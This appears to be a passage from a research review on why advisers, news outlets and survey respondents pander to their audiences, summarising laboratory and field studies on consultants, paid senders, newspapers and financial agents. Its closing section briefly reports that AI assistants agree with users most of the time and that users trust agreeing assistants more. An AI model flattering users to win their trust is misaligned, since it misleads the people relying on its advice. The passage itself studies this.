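Similar reports or decisions are weak evidence of any of these motives. Investors who all sell shares after interest rates rise may be reacting to the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that even after allowing for public news, researchers can rarely tell from records of trades whether investors copied one another for information, reputation or pay. Knowing what the investors believed when they traded would help.

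A better test is to change one part of the situation and see whether the advice changes. Suppose the minister thought a restaurant chain funded the economist, then learns that a trade union does. The economist should become more willing to report job losses if she wants to look unbiased, but not if she wants to look accurate. If the minister's expectations about job losses change but his suspicions about her bias don't, an adviser who wants to look accurate should follow the new expectations, as many of the reporters in the laboratory did.

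Asking experts for their opinions before they hear one another would show how much of their agreement comes from copying. If they still copy when their reports are anonymous, they probably think their colleagues know something, since anonymous reports can't affect their reputations. A worker guessing what his boss thinks should become more honest when the boss keeps his opinion to himself. An adviser trying to get a proposal accepted should become more honest when the audience can no longer choose to do nothing.

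How clients treat an adviser after an unwelcome warning proves correct can also help distinguish pandering from herding. If they return, they had probably doubted the adviser's competence. If they admit that the warning was right but still stay away, they may suspect the adviser's motives or simply dislike having been contradicted.

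## Do people in experiments distort their advice to seem unbiased or truthful?

People do distort their advice to seem unbiased, at least when they can earn more by doing so. In 2011, Chung and Harbaugh had business students at Indiana University act as consultants, each recommending one of two projects to a client. When clients knew that consultants earned the same from either project, the consultants recommended the worse one about 10 percent of the time. When clients suspected that a consultant earned more from project A, consultants without that incentive recommended project B in 51 percent of the cases in which A was better.

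### Consultants whose pay the client can't see

The experiment had four sessions of 20 students, half of them consultants and half clients. In each round, one of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing, and only the consultant knew which. After hearing her recommendation, the client learned the value of a third option, which could be anything from nothing to $10, and chose among the three. The consultant earned a commission if the client chose A or B and nothing if he chose the third option.

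Everyone went through four treatments in the same order, with ten rounds of each. In the first, consultants earned $8 on either project, and clients knew this. In the second, they earned $10 on A and $5 on B, and clients knew this too. In the third, each consultant had an equal chance of either pay scheme, and clients couldn't tell which one she had. In the fourth, consultants again earned $8 on either project, but B was worth only $5 to the client when it was the better project. The table covers the last five rounds of each treatment, after the students had some practice.

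| Treatment | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, known | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher pay for A, known | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden pay, biased consultants | 56% | 19% | 52% (both kinds) | 72% (both kinds) |
| Hidden pay, unbiased consultants | 13% | 51% | | |
| Equal pay, client prefers A | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

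Clients met each consultant only once in a treatment and never knew who she was, so she couldn't build a reputation across rounds. But a client who distrusted her could refuse immediately, which gave even an unbiased consultant a reason to avoid sounding biased.

Suppose that in the third treatment biased consultants always recommend A and unbiased ones tell the truth. A recommendation of A is then right two-thirds of the time, while a recommendation of B is always right. An unbiased consultant who knows that A is better is therefore more likely to earn her commission by recommending B. If half of the unbiased consultants in this position do so, recommendations of B are right two-thirds of the time, but recommendations of A are right only 60 percent of the time, so the temptation to recommend B remains. If nobody minded lying, the temptation would disappear only when recommendations carried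 no information.

The students didn't go nearly that far. Biased and unbiased consultants together recommended the better project 66 percent of the time. The biased ones lied in favor of A and the unbiased ones in favor of B, so the two recommendations were about equally reliable. A client who cared only about his expected earnings would have accepted either one about 66 percent of the time. Clients actually accepted 52 percent of the recommendations of A and 72 percent of those of B. They allowed for consultants who wanted to sell A, but they don't seem to have realized that others would recommend B to avoid suspicion. Over the ten rounds, clients became more willing to accept B, while the unbiased consultants were learning to recommend it falsely.

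Chung and Harbaugh warn that the clients' mistake could be due to chance in a small sample. They count each session as one observation because students in the same session learned from one another. With only four observations, even a difference that appears in every session would arise by chance 1 time in 16. The evidence about the consultants is more convincing. Across the four sessions, unbiased consultants falsely recommended B 38 to 58 percent of the time when their pay was hidden, compared with 4 to 15 percent when clients knew that their pay was equal.

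The fixed order of the treatments is another weakness. The biased consultants may have lied more in the third treatment than in the second because they had practised. Practice doesn't explain the unbiased consultants' behaviour as easily, since their incentive in the second treatment was to lie in the opposite direction.

The "unbiased" consultants were also more self-interested than Morris's economist. They had no preference between A and B, but they disliked refusal, so they lied to make a sale rather than to be listened to on a later question. The experiment supports Morris's prediction about the direction of the lie, but it doesn't show whether an adviser who wants only what is best for her client would lie in this way.

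### When the client already has a favourite

In the fourth treatment, the client had no reason to suspect the consultant of favouring A, but the client had more to gain from A. Consultants falsely recommended A 62 percent of the time and almost never falsely recommended B. The adviser in Che and colleagues' example has the same motive, and oversells the easier proposal for fear that the audience will do nothing.

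Clients took some time to become suspicious, but by the last five rounds they had a fairly accurate idea of what the consultants' advice was worth. Given how often consultants lied, a recommended A was worth about $6.10 to the client on average and a recommended B about $4.60. Clients would have earned the most by accepting A about 61 percent of the time and B about 46 percent. They actually accepted A 58 percent of the time and B 45 percent.

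Consultants who had been unbiased in the third treatment pandered more in the fourth, perhaps because they had learned that an indirect lie could benefit them. The main differences remain significant without these consultants.

### Does it help to disclose the adviser's incentives?

Based on the lying rates in the table, consultants recommended the better project about 90 percent of the time when they earned the same for either project and clients knew it. The rate was 73 percent when all of them earned more for A and clients knew it, and 66 percent when half of them earned more for A and clients couldn't tell which half. So the advice was worse when only some consultants were biased, without disclosure, than when all of them were openly biased, although practice may account for part of the difference.

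Clients overreacted when they knew about the adviser's bias. A recommendation of A was still right 68 percent of the time, but clients accepted it only 45 percent of the time.

An earlier experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in 2005, found disclosure less helpful. The people receiving advice didn't discount it enough for biases they knew about, and advisers misled them more after disclosure, perhaps because the advisers felt it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned. The two experiments used different games, and it isn't clear which is closer to a real meeting with a broker or a doctor. Chung and Harbaugh add that a disclosure rule may lead firms to change what they pay their advisers, an effect that a laboratory experiment with fixed commissions can't measure. Their fourth treatment also shows that removing the bias and telling everybody about it isn't enough to make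 advice honest, because consultants still lean toward what the client likes.

### Paying people to sound truthful

In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) found that rewarding people when their audience judged them to be truthful made them less truthful.

In the main experiment, 750 American social media users took part online, half of them leaning Democratic and half Republican. Half of the participants were senders and the other half were receivers. One question stated that in Texas the rate of violent felonies among US citizens was 213 per 100,000, and asked whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. The receiver first estimated how likely each answer was. The sender learned the right answer and sent the receiver a message saying that the rate was either higher or lower. The receiver then estimated the chance that the message was true.

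Senders chose a message for each of the 11 prior beliefs that a receiver could report, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Sometimes they also knew the receiver's party. Most questions were about subjects where Democrats and Republicans probably want different answers to be true, such as gun laws, Covid restrictions and unemployment under Donald Trump.

Thaler paid one group of senders according to the receivers' ratings and didn't pay another group for ratings. The reward was small, because just ten participants in the experiment received a bonus and a higher rating only raised a sender's chance of getting $100 instead of $10.

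Senders who were not paid for ratings sent false messages 21 percent of the time. Paying senders for ratings raised that rate by 7.3 percentage points, or 34 percent. When the truth went against the receiver's party, the increase was 10.7 percentage points.

The paid senders sent more false messages to receivers who already believed the false answer, as ordinary outlets do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, even though these senders knew the right answer for certain. Among receivers with the same prior belief, they also sent false messages 7.1 percentage points more often when the false answer favoured the receiver's party than when the truth did. This difference in party affected the senders as much as a 29-point difference in the receiver's belief. The unpaid senders did not respond measurably to the receiver's party, but they lied somewhat more often when the false answer favoured their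 own.

Receivers did not rate paid senders lower than unpaid ones, even though they knew in every round how the sender earned money and had all tried the sender's role in a practice round. They rated paid senders 0.3 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They did respond to other information about the sender, rating messages from their own party's supporters 6 points higher than messages from the other party's.

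A third group of senders earned more if receivers judged them more truthful than a rival over the whole experiment. This reward had no clear effect on how often they told the truth, though the estimate is imprecise. The distortion may therefore come from rewarding each message separately. Raters usually judge AI assistants' answers separately too.

### Is it Morris's mechanism?

A sender might expect a Republican to trust good news for Republicans for two reasons. The Republican may engage in motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that favours what he would like to believe. Or he may suspect senders of slanting their messages against Republicans. He would then put more trust in a message that favours his party, because a biased sender would avoid sending it. The second reason is close to Morris's, and a sender who anticipated it would send the same false messages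 as one who anticipated motivated reasoning.

Thaler separated the two in another experiment, in which receivers did not see a sender. Fifty receivers answered questions like the one about Texas by giving a number that they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then showed each of them two messages, one saying that the true figure was higher than their number and the other that it was lower, and they had to say which message was more likely to be true.

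Receivers who have just said that higher and lower are equally likely have no reason to trust one message more than the other, unless they would prefer one of them to be true. They also can't suspect anyone's motives, because nobody chose what to show them. The receivers still said that the message favouring their party was more likely to be true in 38 percent of cases and less likely in 29 percent. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) had already found the same tendency with this method in a much larger sample, on subjects including crime, immigration and climate change.

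Five hundred senders then saw the correct answer and a receiver's number, and picked one of the computer's two messages. Those in the paid group earned more if the receiver had believed the message they picked. Their choice had no effect on what the receiver saw or earned.

Payment raised the share of false choices by about 8 percentage points, close to the effect in the main experiment. Paid senders picked the false message 14.5 points more often when it favoured the receiver's party than when the truth did. Unpaid senders again didn't respond to party. So senders' belief that people trust agreeable news is enough to produce this kind of pandering, even when they don't have a reputation as unbiased to protect.

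That doesn't rule out Morris's motive in the main experiment, where receivers could suspect senders and senders may have acted for both reasons. In the second experiment, picking a false message misled nobody, so it was more like placing a bet than telling a lie. These choices are good evidence of what senders believe about their audience, but weaker evidence of how willing they are to deceive it.

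In some rounds, senders could give up a little of their earnings to be certain of learning the receiver's party, instead of having an even chance of learning it. Between 56 and 63 percent did so on each political question, compared with fewer than half on questions with no political content. When all senders could see the receiver's party, those who had been willing to pay for it chose the false message 41 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the others. This difference might arise because people who buy such information are more inclined to send false messages anyway. But when chance determined which paid senders saw the party, those who saw it also chose false messages 6.5 percentage points more often.

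Senders overestimated how partisan their audience was. In the main experiment, they predicted that receivers who began undecided would rate messages favouring the receivers' own party 30 points higher than messages against it. Among receivers with paid senders, the actual gap was 11 points, and part of that came from what the receivers already believed. Thaler concludes that the senders would have earned more by focusing less on party and more on receivers' stated beliefs.

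### Answers that other students will see

The experiments above paid people to please an audience. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2024) instead examined what people say when the only reward is the good opinion of others. Between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery, illegal immigration and the removal of Confederate statues. Half were promised anonymity. The others read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and in San Diego the screen also displayed their names.

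The public answers were closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations. On the eight sensitive statements that every group answered, the average shift was between 0.11 and 0.33 points on the 0 to 10 scale. An early version of the paper, written before the two larger rounds of the experiment, reported an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Answers about uncontroversial matters, such as school uniforms and import tariffs, hardly changed.

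Still, Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, that the public answers were 30 to 50 percent less informative than the private ones, even for a listener who understands how students distort them.

A small average shift can do this much damage if people differ in how much they care about their image. A listener could correct for a shift that was the same for everyone. But if one student answers 8 because she thinks 8, and another answers 8 because she thinks 5 and worries what her classmates will think of her, the listener can't tell them apart. Braghieri calls this scrambling. Unlike everyone giving the same safe answer, it can happen at almost any point on the scale.

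Braghieri couldn't observe students' true opinions, so he measured how well their answers predicted other things about them. Given one Democrat and one other student chosen at random from the San Diego group, a statistical model would identify the Democrat 82 percent of the time using their private answers and 75 percent using their public ones, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Students could also donate to a group that campaigns for transgender women in women's sports. Private answers about transgender athletes distinguished donors from non-donors 83 percent of the time, and public answers 73 percent. On the uncontroversial subjects, public answers predicted party no worse than private ones.

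Independents and Republicans changed their answers more than Democrats did, so the campus sounded more united than it was. This fits Loury's account of self-censorship. But the answer that cleared a student of suspicion was also the one most of her classmates agreed with, so we can't tell from the results whether she was avoiding a label or pleasing people. The students were also giving opinions instead of advice, and nobody was using their answers to make a decision.

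In a separate experiment, 656 students tried to work out what their peers privately thought. They took public answers at face value unless the experimenter drew their attention to social pressure. In the early version of the paper, students who had been told about the difference between public and private answers guessed the average shift fairly well but were wrong about who had shifted. Most did not recognize that the shift depended mainly on political leaning, and many thought that white and male students had shifted most. As a result, they treated a single public statement as a much better guide to the speaker's politics than it was.

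### What audiences fail to discount

On average, Chung and Harbaugh's clients accepted recommendations about 8 percentage points less often than would have maximized their earnings, but they accepted recommendations of B too often when the consultant's pay was hidden. They allowed for bias when they could infer it from the consultant's pay, but didn't account for how their own suspicion distorted the advice.

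In the experiment in *Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023), people guessed what others would really choose from what those others claimed they would choose when nothing was at stake. The claims made those others look more virtuous than they were. The guessers were reasonably sceptical, but their scepticism didn't depend on how large the exaggeration was, or even on which way it went. People who distrust all such claims equally will sometimes doubt honest ones and still believe too many exaggerated ones.

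People's scepticism also depends on whether they welcome the conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had receivers interpret messages from senders who could withhold information, so a careful receiver should have assumed that silence was bad news. Receivers did this less when the bad news was about themselves. People may therefore give too little scrutiny to an adviser who tells them what they want to hear.

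In most of the models, the audience limits the damage by allowing for distortion in the advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlets, for example, misreport only some of their evidence because readers allow for the slant. Thaler's receivers gave paid senders as much credit as unpaid ones, so that limit was missing. The false messages also favored the receiver's party. An audience that took them at face value would end up with slanted beliefs, unlike Morris's minister, who allows for the adviser's lies.

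### Dislike of lying

These advisers held back mostly because they were reluctant to lie. Of Chung and Harbaugh's 40 consultants, only 7 lied at least 80 percent of the time when lying paid. Another 25 lied between 20 and 80 percent of the time, and 8 lied less often or never. This restraint cost them money, since a consultant who lied 10 percentage points more often earned about 40 cents more, when average earnings were $22. Principle may not explain all of the restraint, because some consultants may just have been slow to see that lying paid, as the unbiased ones were at first when pay was hidden.

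Reluctance to lie changes what the theory predicts. When pay is hidden and the consultant is as likely to be biased as not, consultants with no objection to lying would tell clients nothing useful. If some consultants dislike lying, even slightly, recommendations keep some of their value, because clients know that part of what they hear is true. But the other consultants earn more by exploiting the credibility this creates. If every consultant had been honest and every client had known it, consultants would have averaged about $29 and clients $37.50. Consultants actually averaged $22 and clients about $28.

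An incentive can reduce people's reluctance to send false messages. In Thaler's main experiment, 43 percent of unpaid senders never sent one. Among senders who could earn a bonus for their ratings, the share was 21 percent, even though each had only a tiny chance of receiving the bonus. Most of the incentive's effect came from people who would otherwise have been among the most truthful.

Concern for the other person can outweigh concern for reputation. Grosskopf and Sarin's *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (2010) tested whether reputation can hurt a person who deals with a series of others, as it hurts Ely and Välimäki's honest mechanic. The experiment varied whether new partners could see that person's past choices, using some games in which theory predicted this would help and others in which it would harm. Reputation was seldom harmful, and where it helped, it helped less than predicted.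 When players had to choose between protecting their reputation and being considerate to the other player, they usually chose to be considerate. A mechanic who did the same would replace an engine that needed replacing even if it made him look dishonest, and motorists who expected this would have no reason to avoid him.

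## Do news outlets and paid advisers behave this way outside the laboratory?

News outlets lean toward what their audiences believe, but it is hard to tell whether they do so to seem accurate or because people enjoy agreement. Paid financial advisers also go along with their clients' mistakes, at least when the adviser profits from them.

### Whom people find believable

Outlets have a reason to pander only if people think better of sources that agree with them. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which conclusion, so neither side's study was better on average. Students still found the study that agreed with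 them more convincing and better done. Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that scientists also rated experiments more highly when the results matched their own view of a disputed question.

Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a reader who follows Bayes' rule would also put more trust in a study that agrees with her. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80 percent sure that it deters murder, and she reads one study that finds it does and another that finds it doesn't. Beforehand, she thinks each study is equally likely to be worthless or sound, where a sound study is right 90 percent of the time. After reading both, she should think there is a 55 percent chance that the study she agrees with is sound and a 26 percent chance that the other is.

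She should also still be 80 percent sure about deterrence, because the two studies cancel out. But the students said that reading the studies had made them surer of their original views, which this simple calculation can't explain. In later replications, the effect was less clear when researchers compared people's views before and after the reading than when they asked people how their views had changed.

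Surveys of news audiences show the same pattern. In a 2002 Pew survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro use, nearly 30 percent of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15 percent of liberals. Less than 20 percent of conservatives and more than 35 percent of liberals said the same of National Public Radio. *News Consumption and Media Bias* (Xiang and Sarvary, 2007) cites a 2004 online survey of 73,969 American adults in which nine in ten Republicans said Fox covered the news best, while nearly 70 percent of Democrats named PBS or CNN.

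These answers don't show why people trust the outlets they do. A conservative may think Fox is accurate because its reports fit what she already believes, or may say so because she enjoys watching it. Fox may also have taught her some of those beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to address this last possibility with a Gallup poll of nine Islamic countries, in which people who liked the United States also thought better of CNN. Religious belief, which predicts attitudes toward the United States and is unlikely to have been caused by CNN, was also strongly related to people's opinions of the channel.

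### Forecasts that anyone can check

If outlets slant the news to seem accurate, they should slant it least when their audience will soon learn the truth. Weather forecasters fit this prediction. When they give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time, and their temperature ranges are about as reliable as they claim. A forecaster who predicts snow in New Mexico in July will look foolish at first, but her audience will find out the next day whether she was right.

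Weather is an easy test, though, because people plan around forecasts and may want accuracy there even if they prefer agreeable news about politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at American football, which fans care about intensely though most have little money at stake. If newspapers mainly gave readers what they enjoyed, the *New York Times* should have favoured both local teams, the Giants and the Jets. After allowing for the betting odds, its sports editors picked the Giants more often than the average team between 1994 and 2000, but the Jets less often. Six *Boston Globe* experts in an earlier period favoured the local Patriots more than the average team, but favoured many other teams about as much.

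Predictions are only a small part of sports coverage. Xiang and Sarvary observe that commentary on games varies greatly from one host city to another. The final score shows whether a pick was wrong, but nobody can prove that a commentator praised the home team too much. So the honest picks are good evidence that feedback limits slant, but weak evidence that fans don't want flattering coverage of their team.

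Stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings are harder to interpret. Terence Lim found in 2001 that these forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially for small companies and those with volatile earnings. Lim thought analysts were flattering companies to get private information from them. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest instead that a biased forecast is harder to detect when earnings are volatile, so it does less damage to an analyst's reputation. Other researchers found that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement gets closer, which also fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation.

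Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation accounts for the size of the bias but not its direction. In their model, analysts would be too optimistic only if their clients were already optimistic, and nobody has shown that these clients were. Lim's explanation accounts for both. Both explanations could be true, with analysts wanting to please companies and doing so most when they are least likely to get caught.

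### Television stations with more rivals

Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested whether competition reduces slant, using data on local evening news from 74 stations in 58 of the 60 largest American television markets. The data covered the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election. For each station, they took George W. Bush's share of the time that he and Al Gore spent speaking on air, subtracted one half and squared the result. A station that gave the candidates equal time scores 0, one that split the time 60–40 scores 0.01, and one that gave all of it to one candidate scores 0.25.

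The average score was 0.0057 lower for each additional local news station in a market, enough to turn a 60–40 split into about 57–43. The difference remained when Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for region, population and income, although chance alone would then produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The number of stations explained only 8 percent of the variation among markets.

The score also doesn't reflect which candidate got more time, so it can't show whether stations favoured the one their viewers preferred. Competition could also make coverage more equal even if stations don't care about their reputations. In their review of theories of media bias, Gentzkow and colleagues consider a case where owners want to influence their audience but the audience wants unslanted news. People choose whichever outlet slants less, so each outlet has to slant less than its rival to keep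 them, even if both owners have the same politics.

Competition from rival outlets has made a difference in some well-known cases. In September 2004, Dan Rather of CBS reported that George W. Bush's family had used its influence to get him into the Texas Air National Guard so he could avoid serving in Vietnam. The documents behind the story later appeared to be forgeries. Rather apologized, and four CBS employees eventually resigned, according to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*. Shapiro says in that article that the response might have been different if CBS had owned every outlet.

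Earlier that year, CBS had held back photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq for two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It broadcast them after learning that Seymour Hersh was working on the same story for the *New Yorker*. Competition brought out the truth in this case too, but CBS had delayed because of government pressure rather than its viewers' beliefs.

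### Newspapers that resemble their readers

Most political coverage is never checked against anything as clear as a football score, so outlets have more room to slant it. The clearest evidence of pandering would be an editor who printed one thing and believed another. In 1938, Jessie Daniel Ames reported that southern newspaper editors all personally opposed lynching, but that their papers followed the opinions of the people who provided their revenue. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, southern editorials of the period almost universally condoned lynchings. These editors seem to have feared losing business, possibly for reasons unrelated to whether their papers looked accurate.

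The same company may also give different audiences different news. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, CNN displayed an American flag prominently on its domestic channel but quickly dropped it from its international one. The president of CNN International said that its audience expected a non-American viewpoint.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured political slant in 433 American daily newspapers, which together had 74 percent of the country's daily circulation. They found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted how many news articles in each paper used such phrases, leaving out opinion pieces where they could. A paper that used "death tax" more often than most counted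 as more Republican in its language.

Newspapers in Republican areas sounded more like Republicans. Local politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant, while ownership explained about 4 percent, which Gentzkow and Shapiro couldn't distinguish from zero. Papers with the same owner differed according to the politics of their markets, and papers owned by companies that donated to Republicans didn't sound more Republican after accounting for other differences.

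Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics rather than the other way round. They used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which newspapers probably don't affect much. Slant still followed the politics that church attendance predicted. They also compared postcodes within the same market and found that right-leaning papers sold relatively better in the more Republican ones.

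They used these sales figures to estimate the most profitable slant for each newspaper. The average newspaper's actual slant was close to that estimate. If journalists across the country had been pulling coverage toward their own politics, the average newspaper would have been further to the left or right.

This is strong evidence that readers' politics affect what newspapers print. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and because the measure only compares papers with one another, it doesn't show how far any of them is from the truth. The evidence also doesn't show why readers prefer papers that share their politics. A paper that writes "death tax" hasn't made a claim that could later prove false, so its readers may like the phrase without thinking the paper is better informed.

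### Accurate news or agreeable news

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) offers the main rival to Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation. It assumes that readers like having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. If all readers share a belief, competing papers all slant toward it, and competition lowers prices but doesn't reduce the slant. If readers disagree, papers divide the market and slant toward extreme positions. Harvard Magazine's article, also titled *The Market for News* (2006), quotes Mullainathan and Shleifer's conclusion that competition "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias."

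Competition can make slant worse. Suppose readers' estimates of how many jobs a wage rise will eliminate are spread evenly between 10,000 and 50,000. Each reader buys one paper and dislikes reports far from her estimate as much as reports far from the truth. A single paper selling to everybody would slant its reports toward the middle estimate, 30,000. Two competing papers would slant theirs further, one toward 0 and the other toward 60,000, both outside the range of readers' estimates. They choose such different positions because similar papers would have to compete on price.

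If the true figure is 30,000, each newspaper reports a number between the truth and the belief it caters to, so one reports 15,000 and the other 45,000. A reader who averaged the two would get the right answer. Mullainathan and Shleifer make the same point about a reader with access to all news sources, though few people read that widely.

In Xiang and Sarvary's model, outlets can leave out facts but can't invent them, and news can become more slanted when more readers want only the truth. Those readers may still learn more, because an outlet has to collect more facts than it needs and select from them to slant a story. A reader who knows what the outlet wanted to say can then learn something from how far its report falls short of that.

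Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation theory and Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory both predict that newspapers will reflect their readers' views, but they differ on the effect of competition. The television data favour the reputation theory, because Mullainathan and Shleifer would expect rival outlets to move apart on a subject as divisive as a presidential election. But competition can also restrain owners who want to influence their audience, so the data are stronger evidence against Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory than for Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

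Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tested readers' motives directly. In late 2021, they told about 5,000 Biden and Trump voters what the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office had found about a policy, and then how the *Boston Herald* had covered it. For example, the agency expected a $15 minimum wage to eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. The *Herald* had published one article that mentioned only the job losses and another that mentioned both figures. The researchers told voters about one of these articles, chosen at random.

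Other participants heard about a Republican health plan that would increase the number of uninsured people by more than 20 million but reduce the deficit by over $100 billion. Here the one-sided article mentioned only the increase in uninsured people, so it leaned left. All participants could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s main stories on economic policy. The table shows how hearing about a one-sided article, rather than a balanced one, changed people's opinions and choices.

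| | Change in how accurate they thought the newsletter was (standard deviations) | Signed up after hearing of the balanced article | Change in sign-ups after the one-sided article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, article leaned right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden voters, article leaned left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters, article leaned right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
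| Trump voters, article leaned left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |

The first column supports Gentzkow and Shapiro. All four groups thought less of a newsletter from a paper that had left out half the story, but they thought it was less inaccurate when the omission suited their side.

The Biden voters' choices are the best evidence that people want agreement as well as accuracy. They thought a left-leaning newsletter was much less accurate, almost as inaccurate as a right-leaning one, but they were hardly less willing to read it. Readers who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both. The Trump voters' choices are weaker evidence because a concern for accuracy alone could explain them. These voters didn't mind a right-leaning article, but they also thought it did little harm to the newsletter's accuracy.

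Chopra and colleagues estimated that people gave 41 percent of the weight to accuracy and 59 percent to agreement with their own views, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out equal weights. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement accounted for almost all of the demand. When participants explained their choices in their own words, few said that a like-minded paper would be a useful guide for someone with little time.

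Participants in the experiment knew exactly what the *Herald* had left out, whereas someone who reads only the one-sided article has no way of knowing. Slanted reporting therefore probably does less damage to a paper's reputation for accuracy in real life, so the two motives may be harder to separate there. Helping readers check facts may not change their choices much. In an earlier study, Chopra and colleagues found that adding a fact-checking service to a newsletter didn't necessarily make people's choice of news less partisan.

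If both motives matter, more competition will have mixed effects. Rivals can expose errors that readers care about, but they can also offer each group of readers the slant it enjoys.

### Quoting both sides to look impartial

An outlet can also protect its reputation by refusing to take a side. It has good reason to worry about looking partisan. In a 2011 Pew survey that Gentzkow and colleagues cite, 77 percent of Americans said that news stories tend to favour one side. A reporter who gives two claims equal space may seem fair even if the evidence strongly supports one of them, a practice critics call false balance.

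*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2016) models a journalist who knows the facts and interest groups that can make false claims that sound credible to voters. Because the journalist wants to avoid a reputation for taking sides, she passes on the claims without saying which is right, and voters may learn nothing.

In the extreme case, every neutral journalist quotes both sides and only partisans say who is right. Voters then assume that any journalist who says who is right is a partisan, whatever the evidence, so a neutral journalist who cares enough about her reputation keeps quoting both sides. She avoids suspicion from both sides by giving no answer, like the town official who says a transport plan needs further study.

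Shapiro applied the model to climate change, where public doubt persisted long after most scientists had agreed that human activity was causing warming. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff had found in 2004 that just over half of a sample of articles published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Such coverage fits the model, but a reporter with a deadline and no scientific training might also quote both sides because she can't tell who is right.

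Shapiro finds that voters learn more if the journalist discloses her political leanings. Disclosure gives her less to gain by appearing neutral, and it lets voters give more credit to what she reports against her own side.

Researchers who measure slant by comparing coverage of the two sides can easily miss false balance. Equal speaking time is a reasonable standard for two presidential candidates, and a station that provided it got a perfect score in the 2000 election data. A newspaper that gave equal space to a well-supported finding and a baseless denial would also get a perfect score.

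### Financial advisers and insurance agents

Newspapers usually earn about the same whichever side a story favours, as long as people read it. Financial advisers often earn much more from one recommendation than another, so when they agree with a client, they may be protecting their reputation or their income.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested this with an audit, in which trained people pose as clients and record the advice they get. The auditors presented different portfolios to financial advisers. Some posed as clients who chased returns, which means buying whatever has recently gone up, a habit that advisers profit from. Others had portfolios of cheap index funds, which track the whole market and leave an adviser little to earn.

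The advisers encouraged clients who were making the mistake of chasing returns, but told clients who were doing well with cheap, well-diversified funds to move into actively managed funds with higher fees. An adviser who wanted only to agree with her clients would have approved of both portfolios.

Fees explain both responses, but a wish to agree explains only the first. Advisers may also have wanted to look skilled, because a client who hears that her portfolio is fine may wonder why she needs an adviser. The audit can't separate this motive from the fees, since both favour recommending a change.

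In a statement to Congress about the study, Schoar argued that clients who know little about finance can make the problem worse, because less scrupulous advisers attract them with exaggerated claims and honest advisers then struggle to compete. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's market for news, competition leads sellers to offer what appeals to customers, which may not be good advice.

Field experiments on life insurance agents in India show more pandering. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) found that the agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions. These products were strictly dominated, meaning that customers could have got something at least as good in every respect and better in some. The agents also seemed to care more about the size of the premiums, which determined their commission, than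 about how much cover customers needed.

But the agents also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. This is pandering, though it need not involve reputation. An agent earns nothing unless the customer buys, and correcting a mistaken customer might lose the sale. The consultants in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment had the same reason to recommend the project their clients preferred.

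To separate the motives, researchers would have to change how agents are paid. If agents on a fixed salary still agreed with mistaken customers, they would probably be doing it to be liked or to seem competent. Neither audit tried this, but Anagol and colleagues came closer in a 2013 version of their paper, which studied a new Indian rule that made agents disclose their commission on one product. Agents responded by recommending other products that also paid high commissions but were not covered by the rule.

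The advisers would have had little reason to switch to a product whose commission stayed hidden if they hadn't cared what customers thought of their motives. For them, looking unbiased was a way to keep earning commissions. Chung and Harbaugh's consultants couldn't respond to disclosure this way because they had no such product to recommend.

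## Do users trust AI assistants more when the assistants agree with them?

Users rate an AI assistant as more trustworthy when it agrees with them than when it argues with them. But they rate an unusually flattering assistant little or no higher than an ordinary one, probably because ordinary assistants already agree with users most of the time.

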